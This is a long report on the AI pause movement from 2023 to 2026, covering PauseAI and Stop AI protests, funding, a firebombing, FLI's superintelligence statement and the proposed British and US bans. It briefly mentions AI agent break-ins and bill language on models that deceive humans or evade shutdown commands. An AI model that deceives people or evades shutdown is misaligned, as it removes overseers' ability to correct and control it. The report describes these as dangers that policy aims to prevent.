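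A month later, Stephen Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, argued that AI campaigners could learn from opponents of housebuilding. He wrote that the most effective such group in Britain is called the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. It helped to shape the planning system in the 1940s, and builders in England now need permission, which planners give infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Clare thought AI campaigners should ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, environmental assessments and compensation for people who lose work to automation. If companies could not meet these conditions, development would stop without anyone having campaigned against progress.

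Several people objected in the discussion of *Pausing AI might be good policy but it's bad politics*. One commenter argued that builders are much weaker than AI companies and that governments do not compete over housing, so AI, as the harder problem, might need a more radical message. The same commenter thought Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero British emissions by 2025 had helped make a 2050 target mainstream. Another said that successful campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had openly opposed those technologies. A third said that if no company can prove its system safe, Clare was in effect asking for a pause.

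### From five protesters to several hundred

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, putting his job as head of a software company on hold. The group's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where Politico counted five people. Its members protested at the Bletchley summit that November and in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Holly Elmore organised in the United States. She and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, attended a protest at Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023, according to jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. The protesters opposed "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can recall a model once a company has published its weights. Elmore now runs PauseAI US, which is legally separate from the other national groups.

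The best record of the movement's growth comes from London. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's spring 2026 review of its own work, the chapter had never drawn as many as 50 people to a protest as of spring 2025. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. The chapter describes the march as the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI.

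PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's existing harms. According to the review, each group supplied about half of the 300 marchers, so PauseAI's own turnout was about 150. That was still at least three times its largest turnout as of a year earlier. The march also brought together two camps that had clashed over FLI's letter.

The chapter estimates, "(very) roughly", that attendance doubles every seven months. If 300 people marched in February, that rate predicts

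300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730

nine months later. The chapter's own target was at least 600 at a protest within about six months. On 21 November it led a march from near the BBC's central London office to Downing Street, and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd at "hundreds". Unfortunately that word fits both 300 and 730, so it does not show whether the growth continued.

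The chapter hopes to bring a million people to Westminster. If turnout doubled every seven months, it would reach that number around the end of 2032, almost seven years after the February march. Its leaders do not expect growth to be that steady. They imagine a serious but survivable AI disaster suddenly making millions of people aware of the danger, and they believe the movement must have volunteers and infrastructure ready when it happens.

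The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a mild test of this idea, and only small protests followed. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the event on 17 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face and five days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Dozens marched that month from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and on to City Hall, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă*, a Romanian report citing Euronews. They asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency and urged the companies' staff to resign. But nobody was hurt in the break-ins, so they may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a real disaster.

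Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that a 33-year-old marcher named Chris considered cybersecurity a massive worry but separate from the danger of superintelligence. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the larger systems, which is close to what FLI had asked for.

### Members and money

All the figures in this table come from the groups themselves.

| Group | People and local groups | Money |
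|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, international | Over 2,000 on its Discord server; over 100 volunteers; present in more than 15 countries | Under $600,000 in about three years |
| PauseAI UK | About 20 who regularly work behind the scenes; perhaps 100 who reliably turn out | About £100,000 a year |
| PauseAI US | Over 50 local groups in 25 states | $440,000 a year, projected |

The Discord and volunteer figures are minimums that PauseAI lists as achievements. An older version of the list, from when the group had about €90,000 in the bank and almost everyone worked unpaid, has the same numbers, so they are of little use for measuring recent growth. The Discord figure is also a poor measure of membership, since anyone can join the server.

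The British figures are more informative because PauseAI UK's organisers count as regulars only people who give more than three hours a month outside events. In a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*, one organiser put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before transformative AI at about 20% with the current staff and funding. Ten thousand would be a hundred times the number who now turn out reliably.

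PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. If all of those messages had gone to Congress, each member would have received about nine. A congressional office could easily overlook nine messages, though 194 meetings is a lot for a small organisation.

Elmore's budget has grown too. PauseAI US said that the $100,000 it raised through the funding site Manifund covered more than a third of 2025, which implies that the year would cost less than $300,000. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore gave donors a budget with salaries of $260,000 a year. A later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, projected a budget of $440,000 a year. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US (*PauseAI US*, 2026), enough for more than five months at the projected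 rate.

Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee, started with more than 200 times the yearly budget of PauseAI US. The other PauseAI groups were short of money in 2026. The British chapter was due to lose its funding from the international body in June, and by the start of that month it had raised only about £5,000 of its own. The international body expected to run out of money in October. The British chapter evidently survived, as it was still organising marches in November.

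### What politicians did

PauseAI UK had its greatest success with politicians in August 2025, when more than 60 signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by not giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK's review suggests that the letter contributed to this, which is possible, though Google could have had other reasons.

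That December, several of the signatories spoke in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026 it helped hold a conference in the European Parliament. Speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led the Parliament's work on the EU AI Act.

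Saskia Bricmont, another member of the European Parliament, told the campaigners in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed to see more public support. Her answer supports Elmore's view of how politicians decide, but it also shows that three years of campaigning had not worried enough voters to get even a sympathetic politician to act. Polls had shown majorities for a pause since the week after FLI's letter, but PauseAI had difficulty getting people who agreed with it to do anything.

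The British record also supports Clare. PauseAI UK won its 63 signatures by complaining that a company had broken a promise, and no signatory had to endorse a pause. It has since campaigned for a law making developers liable for harm, which it considers the most useful AI legislation Britain could realistically pass soon. It has also proposed an amendment requiring that the AI Security Institute be told about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Clare might have chosen similar demands, though the chapter's leaders defend the name "PauseAI" because it stops them from watering down their main aim.

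But American companies soon argued against safety rules, which Clare had presented as something nobody could oppose. The industry fought California's SB 1047 even though the bill called for precautions rather than a halt. Calling for safety requirements instead of a "pause" did not end opposition from those who expected the requirements to cost them money.

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought American politics closer to a pause by introducing a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht's critical essay, *Press Play To Continue*, counts this as a form of AI pause because frontier development depends on data centres. He acknowledges that demonstrations had grown and that lawmakers had begun to discuss a pause, but thinks a pause is "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that he treats a pause as swapping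 the present course for a random alternative, which would be foolish if the present course is better than average. Supporters of a pause want the extra time to improve the present course.

Elmore's fear that the issue would become partisan has partly come true, though not as she imagined. Trump became the leading opponent of a slowdown, and two of the best-known politicians on the American left sponsored the construction ban. But about half of Republican voters told pollsters in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

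### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI calls for a pause in AI development and keeps its protests lawful. Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of AI companies in what they describe as nonviolent protests.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). In June 2026 a jury found one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, guilty on four charges, including trespass and unlawful assembly.

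Kaufmyn's lawyers had argued necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Russell testified for her, but the jury rejected the argument. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that because of free-speech concerns, the judge dropped the charge of interfering with a business. He sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

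She reported to jail on 14 August. Her supporters called it the first imprisonment for a protest against AI, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, suggested that she could become the movement's Rosa Parks, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. The comparison is optimistic so far, since only about 20 people had come to the press conference about her sentence, and Gazetteer SF wrote that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators, because the legislators needed to stop the companies.

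In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI member, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did the same. This conditional pledge was a more modest demand than FLI's. Trazzi gave up after about a week for health reasons, while Reichstadter went on for longer. Neither company agreed to stop.

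Trazzi seems to have remained welcome among politicians after the strike. In October, PauseAI UK screened his documentary about SB 1047 in the British Parliament.

### Violence

Late in 2025, one of Stop AI's leaders said that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, had punched him in a dispute over the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared. Stop AI members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

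Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. About an hour later, police detained a 20-year-old man who was threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and identified him as the same person, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. In July a judge set a date for the suspect's preliminary hearing, and details emerged about his mental health, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

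The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had written online that AI would cause human extinction and had praised "warriors" who would kill for their ideas. He had belonged to PauseAI's Discord server for about two years. The group said he had posted 34 messages and had no other involvement, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). In December he had written there that it was nearly midnight and that people needed to act. A moderator replied that the group would ban anyone who called for violence, and it banned him after the attack.

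PauseAI condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. It added that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlets. This claim is plausible but hard to prove, and this suspect had found a peaceful outlet years before. Stop AI also said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

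After the Molotov attack, Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, mentioned an "incendiary article" about himself, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He did not blame the movement by name, and he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reported. Three months later he said publicly that the industry might have to pace itself, so the attack does not seem to have made him more opposed to slowing down.

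### Did protest cost anyone influence?

Social scientists call the influence of a movement's extreme groups on its moderate ones a radical flank effect, which can help or hurt the moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement included a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. Two years later, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted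 a motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

Real violence can reduce support for a movement. In a 2019 study, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for Spain's 15-M protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points after a street riot broke out while a survey was under way.

These results suggest that Stop AI's blockades should have made PauseAI look more reasonable, as long as people could tell the two groups apart. Their similar names make that difficult. After the attack on Altman's house, The Decoder first described the suspect as a likely "Pause AI follower" before adding the group's denial. The results also give a reason to doubt Elmore's expectation that demanding a full stop would make audits look moderate, because in the experiments only tactics, not the demand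 on its own, changed how people saw the moderates.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on AI groups, so the evidence that protest reduced groups' influence comes from individual cases. The most specific claim is from Elmore, who wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of work on AI safety, would not support her group "for political reasons". She did not explain those reasons there, and a funder might decline for many others. If she was right, the refusal would have been a serious loss for an organisation that relied on small donations.

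Some people in AI safety had a poor opinion of PauseAI. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant at its 2026 conference was surprised by how reasonable its strategy seemed and left more inclined to support it. When the international group asked for money that year, a commenter objected that nobody could judge it without also examining its American namesake. The international group's staff promised to explain the relationship more fully later. The two organisations share a name and a slogan, so the conduct of one affects how people see the other, whatever their legal status.

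The wider fear, that protesters would cause companies to stop cooperating with safety researchers, has not come true. In September 2026, after three years of protests outside AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. That summer's break-ins explain the decision much better than the protests. Benifei and the 63 British politicians worked openly with PauseAI, and Russell spoke at its conference and testified for a woman who had chained OpenAI's doors. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was written by employees, may have avoided the word "pause" partly to keep its distance from the protesters, but the need for signatures explains the choice just as well.

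## What came of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence?

By early December 2026, no government had adopted the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI called for in October 2025, but the demand had gone further in politics than the six-month pause had. Within a year of the call, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though neither bill had its government's support. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but the company wants to keep building smarter systems.

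### A thirty-word demand

The Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a single 30-word sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, FLI wrote that many leading AI companies aim to build, within a decade, AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction.

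FLI did not object to AI in general. In its launch release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it argued that AI tools could fuel a "renaissance" and help solve pressing problems.

The ban would end only if both conditions were met, so it would stay if every scientist agreed that a design was safe but the public still did not want it. The pause letter objected to unelected executives deciding such questions, but it did not give the public a veto. FLI did not say who would judge either condition. A government could measure public support with polls or a referendum, though it would have to choose the question and the threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, partly because many of the people best placed to judge a system's safety work for the companies that want to build it.

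Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in FLI's own polling, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. If the poll is anywhere near right, the second condition, strong public buy-in, was far from being met. But the poll doesn't show that most people prefer a ban to regulation. In June 2026, two-thirds of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute chose mandatory safety standards over a temporary ban.

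The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By then the call had more than 50,000 signatures. FLI's counter stood at 71,390 in late July 2026, more than twice the pause letter's total.

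Hinton had not signed the 2023 letter, and he argued then that stopping in America would not stop China. That objection has less force against the Statement, which names no country and asks for a prohibition that any country could in principle join.

### Why FLI changed its request

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
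| When | Immediately | Immediately, but nobody had yet built one |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date |
| What would end it | No condition given | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | Nobody by name, though only governments can prohibit |
| Signatures | 31,810 | 71,390 |
| Well-known names | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak | Hinton, Bannon, Rice, Mullen, Prince Harry |

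FLI gave part of the reason for the change in its launch release, where it argued that technology companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". In 2023 FLI had asked those companies to restrain themselves, and a year later Aguirre acknowledged that they had not, so it made little sense to ask them again.

The 2023 letter's GPT-4 threshold was also out of date. Dozens of models had reached that scale by 2025, so a new call to stop there would have meant stopping nearly all frontier work. A ban on superintelligence is easier to campaign for because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. People who rely on ChatGPT at work, or who think the next model will be fine, can still sign.

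That, along with the Statement's short length, probably explains much of the breadth of its support. The Center for AI Safety had shown in 2023 that a very short sentence attracts people who would argue over a longer one. The drawback is that the Statement would not have stopped any particular training run in the week it came out.

### The case against a ban

When the Statement came out, Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, objected that its wording was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point about "superintelligence", and "development" may be vaguer still. It might cover everything done by a company that says it is working towards superintelligence, or only the last training run, which nobody can identify in advance. Pachocki admitted in November 2026 that OpenAI does not know what abilities its next models will have.

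FLI could fairly answer that it was writing a petition, not a law. It wrote that the Statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That leaves whoever writes the bill with the drafting problem, which caused plenty of trouble in 2026.

If Barnett was right to doubt that anyone can prove an advanced system safe, scientists might never reach the consensus that FLI's first condition requires, and the ban would be permanent. FLI's supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the condition, since nobody should build a system that can't be shown to be safe. They have a better answer to Belrose's complaint that a pause hinders safety research, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let researchers keep studying increasingly capable models up to whatever limit governments set.

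Belrose's other fear, that enforcement would lead to tyranny, applies more strongly to a ban with no end date than to a six-month pause, because enforcement gets harder as computing gets cheaper. If governments gave up enforcing the ban, as Alexander expected, they would avoid tyranny, but the ban would no longer have any effect.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, addressed the objection about China in a September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He argued that superintelligence would threaten every nation wherever it was built, so an American ban must come with a policy of preventing it everywhere, starting with bilateral agreements. This argument works only on governments that expect the builder to lose control, because a government that expects to keep control has a reason to build it first.

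When reporters raised China, Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example gives some hope that enemies can make deals, but less hope that they can do so before a technology is built, because Reagan and Gorbachev were giving up missiles that both sides already had and that inspectors could count.

Miotti also disagreed with the company leaders who wanted to slow down. He wrote that "pacing" would do nothing about the threat of extinction, since it only delays superintelligence. That is too strong if the extra time produces better safety methods, which is Amodei's entire case for pacing. But if those methods never arrive, Miotti is right that pacing only postpones the threat.

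### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, lobbies legislators directly, whereas FLI had mostly collected signatures and PauseAI had marched. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In 2026 it went further and drafted a ban.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and warned that it would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

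The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, so its drafters did not have to measure intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A system qualifies if it could seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the human authorities responsible. Ministers would have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute materially to building such a system.

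This definition works well for a minister responsible for national security, but it is awkward for a developer, who has to know before training a model whether it will be able to defeat the authorities. It could also cover a narrow system that is excellent at hacking and poor at everything else, which nobody would call superintelligent.

Sobel called his bill the first in any G7 parliament to aim at banning superintelligence. A week after he introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. More had supported binding rules, though ControlAI had had much longer to collect those names. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

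Without government support, the bill had almost no chance of becoming law. Sobel had introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that an individual MP proposes and that rarely passes. The Commons set its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that the bill would go little further.

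ControlAI also supported a smaller measure. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers halt a runaway AI system as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government also rejected the idea of a kill switch.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced "forthcoming legislation" to ban superintelligence, in the words of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Some outlets mistakenly reported that Sanders had introduced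 the bill on 3 September, including MeriTalk in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. ControlAI had advised on the bill, according to the Turkish site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, and had been showing its own draft to congressional offices of both parties.

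The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
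|---|---|
| FLI's Statement, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| British bill, 8 September 2026 | AI able to damage national security seriously by defeating human authorities |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's release, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |

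Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" and "a broad range" to "most" narrowed the definition considerably. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the first announcement, and Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence under the first wording. The second would have given OpenAI more room to argue, though still much less than FLI's definition, which requires AI to beat everyone at nearly everything.

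The bill is also stricter than FLI's Statement because it bans superintelligence permanently, and only another Act of Congress could undo the ban. The Statement's prohibition would end once its two conditions were met.

Alongside the ban, the bill contains something close to the moratorium that FLI proposed as a fallback in 2023. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. In the House version, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an "advanced" system is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already released.

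The bill sets a numerical threshold, which the pause letter lacked, and it would stop more than the letter asked for. Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-4 itself over that threshold. FLI had been happy for laboratories to keep improving GPT-4, but the bill would forbid even fine-tuning it.

The pause has no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it, but it was largely a merger of existing agencies. A department that had to hire AI specialists from scratch and write rules that the industry might challenge in court would take far longer. Trump, who opposes such rules, would appoint its secretary. A president who disliked the rules might leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause.

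Once the rules existed, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", under which the government could force them to dissolve. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report, adds that employees who took no part in the decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years.

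Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

### Would it outlaw models already in use?

The American bill's treatment of precursors is its hardest part to defend. The British bill defines precursors as resources, while the American bill defines them as traits of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. It bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six such traits. Press accounts mention the capacity to automate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, evade shutdown commands, and carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

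In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would ban today's models (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). He cites the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list. He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

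His main argument seems right, judging by the wording he quotes. OpenAI has said that Astra can carry out serious cyberattacks, and Anthropic says its models do much of its research. Supporters could reply that models with those abilities are the ones they want to stop. But the ban on precursors would then make the temporary pause nearly redundant for the leading companies, because possessing their best models would be illegal whatever rules the new department set. Casar's assurance that the bill does not affect ordinary AI holds only for weaker systems.

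Ball's complaint about the Statement was borne out when the drafters had to define "development." Their definition included abilities that might lead to superintelligence, and several of those already existed.

### Who supported the American bill

Some employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should be "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported both statements and said that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

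Some people who fear superintelligence disagreed. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called instead for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar said that people inside and outside the technology industry had told him not to impose a domestic pause without an international agreement.

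The bill orders the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements, and it makes export controls part of the policy. But American companies would have to stop first, without waiting for those agreements, a sequence that FLI's critics had attacked in 2023.

By November, Casar was talking about a narrower measure. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, a day after METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's contribution to the research. He then said in a podcast interview that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement could be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Later that month Amodei had his own plan for a legal speed limit on self-improvement, so this part of the sponsors' programme has the best chance of finding allies in the industry.

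Republican support is possible. Bannon, who had signed FLI's Statement, attended the same conference on AI legislation as Sanders in September. According to Miotti, Vice-President Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

### Trump and the midterms

President Trump rejected the premise of a ban the day before Sanders introduced his. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He added that America was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. Casar said the next day that Trump "wants to encourage it".

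In the same speech, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. If this usage spreads, it will cause trouble for the campaign. FLI had chosen "superintelligence" to distinguish a dangerous future technology from useful present tools, and voters who hear the president use it for chatbots could easily mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on chatbots.

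Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

In the election, voters across the country decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. These measures were more about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure than AI research, so the election was not a vote on superintelligence. A town that rejects a data centre may be happy for the company to build it elsewhere.

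The result changes procedure, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings. Both versions of the ban were still in committee after the election and, like all unpassed bills, will lapse when the old Congress ends in January. In a speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would revive his bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if both houses passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each.

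### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Altman, who had not signed FLI's Statement, published his own position with Brockman on 30 November in an essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, a position close to FLI's, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

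They proposed two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these could loosen as safety methods improve and "human capabilities grow". Second, developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They favoured marking the thresholds with perplexity, the measure Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier, alongside other tests. They said the test at the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

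Altman and Brockman's reason for the first principle goes beyond the usual worry about badly designed goals. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. FLI would lift its proposed ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. Altman and Brockman doubt that safety methods alone can ever justify an unlimited system, so on this point they are more cautious than FLI.

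They ask for less than FLI on nearly everything else. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so development would continue until it reached a limit, while FLI's proposal would forbid it until the conditions were met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed, or what would happen to one that did not. The limits are also tied to human capabilities, so if people become more capable mainly by using AI, each better model would help to justify the next.

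In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI companies would complain about the speed of AI as though nobody could do anything about it.

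Altman and Brockman defend OpenAI by arguing that one company cannot do it alone. They wrote that OpenAI's halt in September had come "at a real competitive cost" and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. That is a good argument for a law, but they asked for shared standards among developers and did not endorse the bill already before Congress, which would impose such standards on all of OpenAI's American rivals at once. OpenAI also wants a ceiling that can be adjusted, rather than the permanent one Sanders wants Congress to set.

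### What governments have adopted

No government has prohibited superintelligence, made scientific consensus a condition for building it, or given the public a vote on it. The British government rejected Sobel's bill, and the Trump administration has made clear that it opposes a prohibition.

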